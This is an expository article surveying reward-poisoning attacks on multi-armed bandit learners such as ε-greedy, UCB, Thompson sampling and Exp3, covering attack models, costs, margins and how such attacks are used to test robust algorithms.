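# Reward-poisoning attacks on bandit learners and their use in testing robust algorithms

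## Bandit learners and attackers who alter their rewards

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and observes only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. Researchers first studied the problem with medical trials in mind. Today websites use bandit algorithms to pick headlines, place ads and order search results. A bandit algorithm has no information except the rewards it receives, so anyone who can alter the rewards can steer its choices. Computer scientists call this reward poisoning. Since 2018 they have regularly published such attacks, usually demonstrated in simulation, and they also use the attacks to test algorithms designed to withstand them.

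### Choosing articles for a news site

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) begins with the example of a news site. The site shows each visitor one of K articles, and the visitor either clicks or doesn't. Each article is an arm, showing it is a pull, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Arm i has a true mean reward μ_i, which here is the share of visitors who would click on that article. The learner (the bandit algorithm) does not know these means at first. In the stochastic version, every pull of arm i draws a fresh reward from a fixed distribution with mean μ_i.

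The learner never observes whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. It therefore has to use some pulls on articles that look poor, in case their results so far are due to chance (exploration), while showing most visitors the article that looks best (exploitation). Learners differ in how they balance the two. N_i is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i so far, and μ̂_i is the average reward from those pulls.

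The simplest rule, ε-greedy, pulls a random arm with a small probability ε_t in round t and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average μ̂_i.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, pulls the arm with the largest value of

μ̂_i + 3σ√(log t / N_i)

where σ measures how noisy single rewards are. This is the form that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attacked; textbook versions for rewards between 0 and 1 have a different constant. The square root is a bonus for ignorance, and it shrinks as the arm collects pulls. An arm can come out on top because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to pull it.

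Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the usual method, in which an article with S_i clicks and F_i non-clicks gets the distribution Beta(S_i + 1, F_i + 1). This distribution lies between 0 and 1 and narrows around the observed click rate as data accumulate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) has a three-armed example in which the algorithm pulls the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so all the exploration goes to the third arm, the only other one that might still turn out best.

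LinUCB carries the UCB idea over to arms with features. Arm i comes with a vector x_i (the article's topic, say, and the visitor's location), and the model takes the mean reward to be θᵀx_i for some unknown parameter vector θ. The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, and pulls the arm with the largest value of

θ̂ᵀx_i + w√(x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i)

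Here A is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all past pulls, and the weight w sets how much the learner explores. The bonus is large for arms whose features point in a direction where the learner has little data. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced the algorithm in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* and tested it on more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. Their basic version fits a separate θ to every article. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) study linear bandits with a single θ for all arms in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Below, "LinUCB" means the version with a shared θ. With a shared θ, an attacker who falsifies the reward on one arm can also shift the apparent value of the others.

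### Regret

Total clicks are a poor yardstick, since some sites simply have better articles than others. Researchers instead measure what the learner lost by not always pulling the best arm:

R(T) = T·μ* − (μ_{I_1} + … + μ_{I_T})

R(T) is the regret over T rounds, μ* is the largest of the true means, and I_t is the arm the learner pulled in round t. If the better of two articles has a click rate of 10% and the other 6%, showing the worse one to a million visitors loses 0.04 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 clicks. Choosing between them by coin toss for each visitor loses 20,000.

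A bandit learner is judged by how fast its regret grows with T. The coin-tossing site loses two clicks per hundred visitors in its first week and still loses two per hundred ten years later. Its regret grows linearly, which counts as failure because the site has not improved with experience. If regret grows like √T, four times as many visitors only double the regret, and the loss per visitor falls towards zero. If it grows like log T, doubling the number of visitors adds only a fixed amount.

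Slivkins proves both kinds of regret bound for UCB1, the standard version of UCB. Whatever the click rates, its regret is at most a constant times √(KT log T). It is also at most a constant times log T times the sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms, where Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is the gap between arm i and the best arm. This logarithmic bound is far better when the gaps are wide, but useless when an inferior arm nearly ties with the best one. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that regret must grow at least logarithmically. For ε-greedy with ε_t shrinking roughly like t^(−1/3), Slivkins gives a bound of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a constant ε_t, ε-greedy never stops exploring, and its regret is linear even when nobody attacks it, so linear regret in such a simulation does not prove that an attack succeeded.

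Low regret makes a learner vulnerable because, to achieve logarithmic regret, it must pull each arm that looks inferior only on the order of log T times. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) observe in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that UCB and its relatives base most of their decisions on a few observations from an initial phase. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad early on, the learner will rarely pull it again, which is why some attacks succeed with total changes to the rewards of only order log T.

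### The attack loop

Jun and colleagues place an attacker between the environment and the learner. Each round then runs like this:

1. The learner pulls an arm I_t.
2. The environment generates the clean reward r_t^0, whose mean is the true mean of that arm.
3. The attacker looks at the arm and the clean reward and picks a change α_t. Leaving the round alone means α_t = 0.
4. The learner receives the poisoned reward r_t = r_t^0 − α_t.
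5. The learner updates its averages with r_t, as if it were genuine, and the next round begins.

Because α_t is subtracted from the reward, a positive α_t lowers it. On the news site, α_t = 1 erases a click and α_t = −1 adds a fake one. Jun and colleagues allow α_t to be any real number, but a system that stores clicks as zeros and ones would reject arbitrary values. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) keeps the altered reward between 0 and 1.

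Jun and colleagues consider attacks on large commercial systems, where arm selection, reward collection and policy updates happen in different places. An attacker could alter the reward when one module joins a click to the article it belongs to, or when that record is sent to the module that updates the learner.

Attackers can falsify more than rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes reward poisoning from context poisoning, in which the attacker changes the features the learner observes, and from action poisoning, in which the attacker replaces the arm the learner selected with another. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), attackers cannot alter genuine feedback and can only add fake records, each with a valid reward, much as a seller adds fake reviews. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon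 and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker further, allowing fake records only in the historical data that initialise the learner and no access once the learner goes live.

### What the attacker wants, spends and knows

Some attackers want the learner to almost always pull a particular suboptimal arm, called the target arm g, with μ_g < μ*. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the usual criterion for success as T − o(T) pulls of the target at a total attack cost of o(T), where o(T) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of T as T grows. Jun and colleagues give the example of someone who makes a news site show readers from one political camp only the articles that harden their views.

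Other attackers only want to increase the learner's regret. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker aims to raise regret to order T, no matter which bad arms the learner pulls.

A successful promotion attack also causes damage, since pulling the target T − o(T) times adds regret of about (μ* − μ_g)·T. But damage can occur without promotion, as when a learner keeps switching among several poor articles and has linear regret without favoring any one of them. So in the stochastic problem, a guarantee of sublinear regret rules out a successful promotion attack. Regret is still a poor way to detect promotion when the target is nearly as good as the best arm, because even a complete takeover then adds little regret. In adversarial bandits, where rewards follow no fixed distribution, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make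 any learner with sublinear regret choose a target arm in nearly every round, while the total change to the rewards stays sublinear in T. The paper leaves open how to defend against promotion as opposed to damage.

Experiments also differ in what they hold fixed. In attack papers, the attacker can usually alter the rewards without limit, and researchers measure the attack cost, the sum of |α_t| over all rounds. In papers on robust learners (learners with a proven regret bound under attack), the attacker has an attack budget C, and researchers measure how much regret the attack causes. The two kinds of results are not directly comparable, because an unlimited attacker can keep altering rewards until round T, while one with a budget may use it up early and leave the learner many rounds of unaltered rewards in which to recover.

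An attacker who pushes other arms down must also decide how far below the target to push them. Here ε denotes this margin, and ε_t denotes the exploration probability of ε-greedy.

The attacker in Bogunovic and colleagues' model knows nearly everything, including the true parameter θ, the arm the learner just pulled and the noise in that round's reward. Jun and colleagues let the attacker know the learner's algorithm and the noise level σ but not the true means. They say the attack would be trivial if the attacker knew the means. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) includes an attack that needs no knowledge of the learner's algorithm. This range of assumptions makes sense because an attack is more alarming if it requires less knowledge, and a defence is worth more if it works against a better-informed attacker.

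### Strong and weak attackers

On the order of moves, however, defence papers have often allowed the attacker less power than attack papers assume. A strong attacker sees which arm the learner pulled before changing the reward, as in the loop above. A weak attacker must fix its changes to all K arms before the pull. In Lykouris and colleagues' protocol, the learner first sets a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a clean reward for every arm. The attacker then alters any of these rewards, knowing the draws, the probabilities and all past pulls. The learner then draws its arm. The weak attacker therefore sees more rewards than the strong one, but it can't see the current pull before it acts.

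*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers an attack that lowers the reward below the mean of the second-best arm whenever the learner pulls the best arm. A strong attacker corrupts rewards only in the rounds when this happens, and against some learners the total corruption it needs is of order log T. A weak attacker cannot tell which rounds those will be, so it has to corrupt the best arm's reward in all T rounds, which brings the total to order T.

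In the earlier example of two articles with click rates of 10% and 6%, an attacker must lower the better article's reward by a little over 0.04 per round on average to make it look worse than the other. If the deceived learner still shows the better article 5,000 times in a million rounds, a strong attacker must change rewards by a total of a little over 200, and a weak attacker by a little over 40,000.

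This arithmetic holds only if the learner is unpredictable, and UCB is predictable. Apart from ties, its past rewards determine its next pull, so an attacker who knows the rule and the history can predict that pull and loses nothing by moving first. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about deterministic learners in general. Thompson sampling randomises in every round. With ε-greedy, the attacker can predict the greedy pulls but not the exploratory ones. Some robust learners pull arms at random so that a weak attacker cannot predict their choices, but Wang and colleagues note that this does not protect them against a strong attacker.

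*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that the strong attacker is more realistic, since a malicious user of a recommender system sees the recommendation before deciding what feedback to give. Lykouris and colleagues motivate their weak attacker with an example of click fraud, in which a bot keeps searching to bring up a certain ad and then declines to click, so that the ad looks unpopular and a competitor gains. But this example also supports the strong model, because the bot sees the ad before it declines to click. The weak model seems a better fit for disturbances that don't depend on what the learner does, like their other example of a restaurant that gets worse reviews while there is construction next door.

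Papers label weak and strong attackers inconsistently, so it is safer to check the protocol than to rely on the name. Wang and colleagues call the weak attacker a "medium adversary" and its changes "corruption", and reserve "attack" for the strong case. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* classifies *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* under weak attacks, although the latter's online attacker observes the learner's decision before poisoning the reward.

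### Counting the cost and the loss

For a strong attacker, the natural attack cost is the change to the pulled arm's reward, summed over rounds. A weak attacker also alters rewards that the learner never receives, so Lykouris and colleagues sum the largest change over all K arms in each round. The largest change is never smaller than the change to the pulled arm, so a budget of C = 100 allows a weak attacker to do less than a strong one, even setting aside who moves first. Zeng and colleagues instead count the number of fake records, reasoning that the attacker's effort goes into generating fake interactions.

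Regret also has two versions, one computed from the clean rewards, as in the formula above, and one from the poisoned rewards, as though the falsified clicks were real income. For click fraud and fake reviews, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, favour a measure that ignores the corrupted rewards, because the site's operator doesn't care how well it did on fake clicks. Bogunovic and colleagues say the choice depends on whether a fake ad click is worth something to the operator.

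Clean regret and poisoned regret differ by at most order C, where C is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards, because the attack can change the learner's total reward and the best fixed arm's total by at most C each. The choice between the two measures hardly matters when C is small, but it can determine whether a learner passes or fails when C is large. Gupta and colleagues describe two arms with rewards of exactly 0 and 1, and an attacker who swaps the rewards with probability 1/2 in each of T rounds. The expected value of C is T/2 and the arms become indistinguishable, so clean regret is of order T for any learner. Yet Exp3, an algorithm designed for arbitrary reward sequences, keeps its poisoned regret to order √T, because its gains in the swapped rounds offset its losses in the others.

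A related mistake in simulating target-arm attacks is to score the learner against the arms' apparent means under attack. A learner that the attacker completely controls will then seem to do well, because the attack is designed to make the target arm look best. Below, regret is calculated from clean means unless otherwise stated.

| Work | Attacker sees the pull first? | Attack cost | Regret computed from |
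|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | yes | change to the pulled arm, no limit | clean means |
| Lykouris and colleagues | no | largest change over all arms, at most C | poisoned rewards |
| Gupta and colleagues | no | largest change over all arms, totalling C | clean means |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | yes | change to the pulled arm, at most C | clean means |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | change to the pulled arm, at most C | clean rewards as drawn |

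As recently as 2026, Zeng and colleagues remarked that work on robust bandits typically assumes a weaker attacker than work on attacks does. A regret guarantee proved for an attacker who moves before the learner, such as Gupta and colleagues', does not cover the attacker that Jun and colleagues studied. Guarantees against stronger attackers do also cover weaker ones.

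## Attacks that work on any learner

An attacker can promote a target arm without knowing how the learner picks its arms. The attacker lowers the reward whenever the learner pulls any other arm, so that the target looks like the best one, and then waits for the learner to find it. These attacks differ in how much they subtract from the reward and in what the attacker has to know to choose that amount.

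### The oracle attack

Jun and colleagues start with an attacker who knows the true means. When the learner pulls arm i, this attacker subtracts

α_t = max(μ_i − μ_g + ε, 0) if i ≠ g, and α_t = 0 if i = g

This "oracle attack" lowers the apparent mean of every better arm to μ_g − ε and leaves unchanged any arm that is already at least that far below the target. Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the second is the target, and the margin ε is 0.1. The attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reward from the first arm, lowering its apparent mean to 0.3, and leaves the third arm's rewards unchanged because its mean is already below 0.3.

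Since the attacker takes the same amount off an arm every time, the poisoned rewards still come from fixed distributions with the usual noise. The learner faces an ordinary stochastic bandit in which the target happens to be the best arm, and its regret guarantee covers that bandit as much as any other. Let R̃(T) be the learner's expected regret computed from the poisoned means. Every non-target pull adds at least ε to it, so

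ε × (expected number of non-target pulls) ≤ R̃(T)

If the learner guarantees regret of order log T, it pulls non-target arms only O(log T) times and the target arm in the other T − O(log T) rounds. The attacker changes the reward only when a non-target arm is pulled, by at most the largest gap plus ε each time, so the attack cost is also O(log T).

This argument relies only on the learner's regret bound, so the attack exploits the learner's ability to learn well. An attacker can't take over a news site that picks between two articles by coin toss, because the site shows the target half the time whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has to keep altering rewards in the other half of the rounds indefinitely. The attacker can take over a learner with regret of order √T by changing rewards by a total of order √T, and one with regret of order log T by a total of order log T.

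Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack impractical because real attackers almost never know the means. But in a simulation, the researcher sets the means and can give them to the attacker, so the attack is easy to run. Several papers on robust learners use it as a test, including in linear problems.

### Attackers who don't know the means

A cruder version subtracts the same constant A from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues show that against a learner with logarithmic regret, this constant attack succeeds if and only if A is larger than the largest gap, max_i(μ_i − μ_g). They ran it against ε-greedy and UCB for 10,000 rounds on two arms with means of 1 and 0, the second being the target. With A = 1.2, the learner pulled the target in nearly every round. With A = 0.8, the attack must fail because the better arm still appears to have a mean 0.2 higher than the target's. The attacker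 then subtracts 0.8 in almost every round, or close to 8,000 in total. Choosing too large an A is safer than choosing too small a one, but it changes rewards more than necessary if some gaps are much smaller than A.

Liu and Shroff, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, replace the guess with an estimate. Their attack has the name "adaptive attack by constant estimation", or ACE. The attacker keeps its own averages of the clean rewards, μ̂_i⁰, which its tampering does not distort. When the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

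α_t = max(μ̂_i⁰ − μ̂_g⁰ + β(N_i) + β(N_g), 0)

where

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) )

The first two terms estimate the gap, and the β terms allow for error in the estimate. β(n) is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every clean average stays within β of its true mean in every round. For two arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.31 after one pull, 0.14 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred. As long as the averages stay within these limits, the attacker subtracts more than the true gap, but exceeds it by at most 2β(N_i) + 2β(N_g).

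Liu and Shroff's theorem covers any learner whose regret is of order log T with high probability. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, their ACE attack makes the learner pull the target arm T − o(T) times, and the total change to the rewards is of order log T times the sum of max(μ_i − μ_g, 0) + 4β(1) over the non-target arms. The attacker must know σ but doesn't need to know the arms' means or the learner's algorithm.

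Liu and Shroff's proof that the learner makes only order log T non-target pulls has a weak step. It reuses their argument for the constant attack, in which the poisoned means are fixed at a constant distance below the target. Under ACE, the attacker subtracts less as its estimates improve, so if the learner keeps pulling an arm, its poisoned rewards drift upwards and the margin shrinks towards zero. A regret bound for arms with fixed means doesn't automatically apply to arms whose means drift. Adding a constant ε to the formula would at least stop the margin from vanishing.

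ACE worked in Liu and Shroff's simulations, which attacked ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. They used two arms with means of Δ and 0, and the worse arm was the target. The noise was σ = 0.1, and they ran 100 trials with T = 100,000 for various values of Δ. The number of target pulls grew linearly with time, while the attack cost grew roughly logarithmically. The attack cost was higher for larger Δ, and it was highest for UCB. ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack on ε-greedy and a much higher one than their tailored attack on UCB.

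Liu and Shroff attribute the higher attack cost against UCB to its continued exploration of arms that look inferior. ACE's shrinking margin probably adds to that cost. UCB returns to an arm once the arm's bonus, which falls like 1/√N, exceeds its apparent shortfall. Under ACE the shortfall also falls at roughly 1/√N, so the bonus stays close to the shortfall for much longer than it would with a fixed margin.

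ACE's changing subtractions also make it easier to detect. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes a test in which the learner puts an interval of half-width β around each arm's running average and raises an alarm if an arm's intervals from different rounds have no point in common. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ. The paper proves that, when the first reward is high enough above the target's mean, an attack on UCB or ε-greedy that escapes this test is unlikely to succeed with only a small total change to the rewards. It lists the attacks of Jun and colleagues and of Liu and Shroff among those the test can detect. The oracle and constant attacks seem to be exceptions, because lowering every reward from an arm by the same amount, such as 0.6, from the first pull onward doesn't make its average drift.

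### When rewards have a floor

When rewards are zeros and ones, such as clicks, the attacker can erase some of the clicks at random, since it can't subtract 0.6 from a single click. To lower a click rate from 0.9 to 0.3, it erases each click with probability two-thirds. This reduces the reward by an average of 0.6 per pull, the same as subtracting 0.6 every time.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* describes an even simpler attack for rewards between 0 and 1, which replaces every non-target reward with 0. The attacker doesn't need to know or estimate the arms' means. The target then leads every other arm by its own mean, μ_g, and for a learner like UCB the total corruption is at most of order (K − 1)·log T/μ_g². This bound is small for a mediocre target but large for one that rarely earns a reward. If μ_g is 0, the attack fails because all arms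 look the same.

The paper acknowledges that this attack may lower rewards "too much" and offers a variant of ACE that subtracts twice the estimated gap, so that an arm better than the target ends up at least as far below it as it was truly above. This keeps the margin from vanishing, but with true means of 0.9 and 0.4, the better arm would need an average reward of −0.1 or less, which is impossible when rewards can't go below 0.

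*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* points out that most earlier attacks implicitly assume rewards can be set arbitrarily far below the target's average. Its own attack requires that, when the attacker injects fake records, the lowest valid reward is a certain distance below the target's average at that moment. According to the same paper, Zeng and colleagues have since shown that an attack can succeed even when the target's mean equals the lowest valid reward.

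The floor also limits how small an attack's total change to the rewards can be. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves that once t is large enough, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, no matter what rewards between 0 and 1 it received. An attacker whose total change is of smaller order than log T therefore can't push UCB's regret to order T. Without a floor, one huge subtraction can keep UCB away from an arm for a very long time. For that case, Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proves a lower bound on the total change of only order √(log T) and gives an attack that comes close to it.

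The same strategy doesn't work on ε-greedy. If ε-greedy's exploration probability falls like 1/t, it pulls the better arm by chance about log T times, whatever the attacker does. The attacker has to cancel the gap Δ on each of those pulls, so Zuo's lower bound for ε-greedy is of order Δ·log T.

### Raising the target instead

An attacker could also leave the other arms alone and add max_i μ_i − μ_g + ε to the reward whenever the learner pulls the target. The target would again look best by a margin of ε. But the attacker must then alter the reward on every target pull, and a successful attack produces T − o(T) of them. Jun and colleagues dismiss this option because the total added reward is of order T. With a best mean of 0.9, a target mean of 0.4, a margin of 0.1 and 5,000 rounds, the total is almost 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000.

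The effect of raising the target's rewards also wears off faster. If the attacker stops, the learner keeps pulling the target and receives its genuine rewards, which bring the inflated average back down. A falsely low average lasts longer, because the learner rarely pulls that arm and so collects few genuine rewards to correct it. According to *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Feng, Parkes and Xu proved in 2020 that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling are robust to attackers who can raise rewards but not lower them.

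### How the margin sets the cost

"Order log T" hides a constant that depends heavily on ε. A small margin is cheaper per pull, but the learner then needs many more pulls to notice that the target is better. Jun and colleagues' analysis of UCB allows a rough calculation. An arm that looks ε worse than the target still attracts pulls as long as its bonus, 3σ√(ln t/N), is larger than ε. By round T the learner has therefore pulled it about

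N ≈ 9σ² ln T/ε²

times. Take two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.4, the second being the target, with σ = 0.1 and T = 5,000. Then 9σ² ln T is about 0.77, and each non-target pull costs the attacker 0.5 + ε. The table gives the resulting estimates. They ignore noise in the averages and do not come from a simulation. The formula also leaves out the target's own bonus and so overstates the number of pulls, and the last two columns put that bonus back in.

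| Margin ε | Non-target pulls, simple formula | Attack cost | Pulls with the target's bonus | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 46 | 61 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 7,666 (more than T) | none | about 1,300 | about 660 |

At a margin of 0.01, the simple formula gives more pulls than there are rounds, so 5,000 rounds are too few for UCB to settle on the target. UCB would still pull the better arm in about a quarter of the rounds, and the attack would require about a hundred times as much corruption as with a margin of 0.3.

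In this example, the total corruption the attacker needs keeps falling as the margin grows. Zuo estimates that holding UCB to c pulls of a better arm takes total corruption of roughly (Δ + 3σ√(log T/c))·c. This rises with c, so the attacker does best to lower the arm's reward by a large amount on its first pull, which here would take about 1.4. If rewards can't go below 0, the margin can't exceed the target's mean of 0.4, and the attack needs total corruption of at least about 4.

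An attacker without a budget can live with a poor margin, because a small ε only makes the attack dearer. Under a fixed budget the margin can decide whether the attack does any harm at all. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests learners over 5,000 rounds with a budget of C = 25, among other values. If the attacker in the two-armed example has that budget, the same estimate gives these outcomes for plain UCB:

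- With a margin of 0.3, the attacker never runs out. The learner pulls the target in all but about eight rounds, and its regret is about 2,500.
- With a margin of 0.1, the money runs out at around round 1,100. The learner recovers soon afterwards with a regret of roughly 550.
- With a margin of 0.01, the money is gone by about round 110. One or two clean rewards then put the better arm back in front, and regret due to the attack is only about 30.

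So with the smallest margin, even a learner with no protection would seem robust. Bogunovic and colleagues still used this margin, 0.01, for the oracle attack when they tested robust learners for linear bandits. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also uses 0.01, and its attacker stops when the budget C runs out. The two-armed estimate does not apply directly to these experiments, because a linear learner shares information between arms and needs a different number of pulls.

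The two attacks also set the 0.01 margin relative to different arms. Bogunovic and colleagues push other arms to 0.01 below the target. In the other paper, the attacker has no target and acts only when the learner pulls one of the better half of the arms, pushing that arm's reward to 0.01 below the worst arm. The learner then turns to the best of the arms that the attacker leaves alone, which may be well above the worst, so the effective margin can be much larger than 0.01. With either attack, a robust learner's success at one small margin and one fixed budget is weak evidence of robustness unless a standard learner failed under the same attack. Comparing learners at several margins gives much stronger evidence.

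### Learners built for arbitrary rewards

Exp3 and other learners for adversarial bandits have regret bounds that hold for any sequence of bounded rewards, even one that an opponent has designed to hurt them. This makes it simpler to prove that poisoning works against them. Ma and Zhou, in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, observe that a poisoned sequence of rewards is just another sequence, so the regret bound holds for it too. The proof does not require anything to stay fixed over time, and it avoids the gap in the proof for ACE.

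Ma and Zhou assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a learner whose regret is at most of order T^a, with a between 1/2 and 1 (1/2 for Exp3). They work with losses, restated here as rewards. In the easy case, the target always earns at least some constant ρ > 0. The attacker sets every non-target reward to 0 and leaves the target alone, as the attacker does in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks*. Each non-target pull then adds at least ρ to the regret under the poisoned rewards, so the learner makes at most order T^a/ρ such pulls. The attacker changes the reward by at most 1 on each of them, so the total change is also at most of order T^a/ρ.

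A target that sometimes earns nothing is harder to promote, since other arms can't go lower than 0. The attacker then has to raise the target after all. To avoid a cost of order T, it raises the target by an amount that fades over time. Whenever the target's reward in round t is below

t^(a+b−1)

the attacker lifts it to that level, where b is a number between 0 and 1 − a that the attacker chooses. A larger b makes the target more attractive but costs more per pull. The best compromise, b = (1 − a)/2, brings both the number of non-target pulls and the attack cost to order T^((1+a)/2). Against Exp3 that is T^(3/4), compared with √T in the easy case. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm, only an upper limit on its regret rate.

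Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works on every learner with that regret rate must change the rewards by a total of at least order T^a. Their proof uses a version of Exp3 that adjusts its probabilities in steps of order T^(−a). Suppose a non-target arm always gives the maximum reward of 1. Exp3 moves away from this arm only when it receives a reward below 1, which happens only if the attacker lowers the reward. Because the steps are so small, the attacker has to lower the rewards by a total of order T^a before Exp3 drops the arm. This lower bound matches the total change the attack makes in the easy case. In the general case, closing the gap between T^a and T^((1+a)/2) is an open problem.

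They tested both cases on two arms, averaging over ten trials. The better arm always gave a reward of 1, and the target always gave 0.5 in the easy case and 0 in the hard one. They attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, a robust version that Yang and colleagues published in 2020 and that has to be given an attack budget in advance. Without an attack, Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of a million rounds in the easy case and 0.8% in the hard one. The table shows the results for T = 1,000,000, with b = 0.25 in the hard case.

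| Learner | Budget it prepared for | Target pulls, easy case | Attack cost | Target pulls, hard case | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | about 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | about 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Ma and Zhou conclude that ExpRb is more robust than Exp3 but fails to defend against the attack. The second conclusion is a little harsh, because in every row the attacker changed the rewards by a larger total than the budget ExpRb was configured for. The total ranged from about 1.5 times that budget in the easy case with the largest budget to 140 times in the hard case with the smallest. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that their attacker has no fixed budget, so these runs do not test ExpRb's guarantee. They do show how much configuring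 ExpRb for a

 larger budget can demand of an attack. With the largest budget, the attacker in the hard case had to change rewards by an average of more than half a unit per round, out of a possible 1, to get the target pulled about half the time.

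## Attacks computed from one learner's selection rule

An attacker who knows the learner's selection rule can calculate the smallest reward change that will keep the learner from choosing an arm. The oracle attack and ACE don't use this knowledge, and subtract roughly the gap between two arms from the reward on every non-target pull. Jun and colleagues instead used the numbers the learner compares to design one attack for ε-greedy and another for UCB.

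### ε-greedy

Except when it explores, ε-greedy pulls the arm with the highest average, so the attacker has to keep every other arm's average below the target's. Slightly below isn't enough, because the target's average is noisy and will sink later if its first rewards were lucky. To allow for this, the attacker uses ACE's error term β(N), which with probability at least 1 − δ limits how far any arm's clean average strays from its true mean after N pulls. The target's average can therefore be at most β(N_g) too high now and at most β(N_g) too low later, since β shrinks as pulls accumulate. In total it can't fall by more than 2β(N_g). So whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker makes the smallest change that gives

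μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_g − 2β(N_g)

and leaves the target's own rewards alone. An average is a sum divided by a count, so this condition fixes the change exactly. Let N_i include the current pull, and let S_i be the sum of the rewards the learner received from arm i before this round. Then

α_t = max( S_i + r_t^0 − N_i·(μ̂_g − 2β(N_g)), 0 )

Here S_i + r_t^0 is the arm's total reward if the attacker leaves this round's reward unchanged, and the subtracted term is the highest total the attacker can accept.

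Jun and colleagues prove that the learner then pulls the target in every greedy round. It pulls other arms only when it explores at random, which the attacker can't prevent. Write D_i = max(μ_i − μ_g, 0) for how much better arm i is than the target. The changes to arm i's rewards add up to less than N_i·(D_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_g)), so each pull costs the attacker little more than D_i once the averages have settled. If the exploration probability falls like 1/t, the total attack cost is of order

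(sum of D_i) · log T + σK√(log T)

up to log log T factors. The attacker doesn't need to know the exploration schedule.

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards and ε_t = 1/t, in 1,000 trials. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 times without it. Little improvement was possible, because the compulsory first pull and random exploration would send the learner to the better arm about five times regardless of the attack. The attacker's total change to the rewards grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was wider.

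### UCB

Against UCB, a lower average is not enough, because an arm's bonus 3σ√(log t/N_i) grows while the arm waits. The attacker therefore adds a margin Δ₀ of its own choosing. It does nothing in the first K rounds, when UCB tries each arm once. After that, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker enforces

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_g − 2β(N_g) − Δ₀

with the change

α_t = max( S_i + r_t^0 − N_i·(μ̂_g − 2β(N_g) − Δ₀), 0 )

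Δ₀ limits non-target pulls as the margin ε does in the oracle attack. Jun and colleagues prove that each non-target arm is pulled at most 2 + 9σ² log T/Δ₀² times. The attack cost is at most this number times the sum of D_i + Δ₀ over the non-target arms, plus a term for errors in the averages. For a fixed Δ₀, this bound on the cost is of order log T.

A larger Δ₀ means fewer pulls, but increasing it stops helping at around σ√(log T), when the learner hardly returns. An attacker who knows T in advance can choose a Δ₀ of that size and reduce the total change to the rewards to order Kσ√(log T), plus a term that depends on the gaps but doesn't grow with T. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can do as well.

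In the UCB simulations, which ran for 10 million rounds, the learner pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds when attacked, compared with 156 times without an attack. One of the 2 exceptions was the compulsory first pull, so the attack needed to poison only one reward in the whole run.

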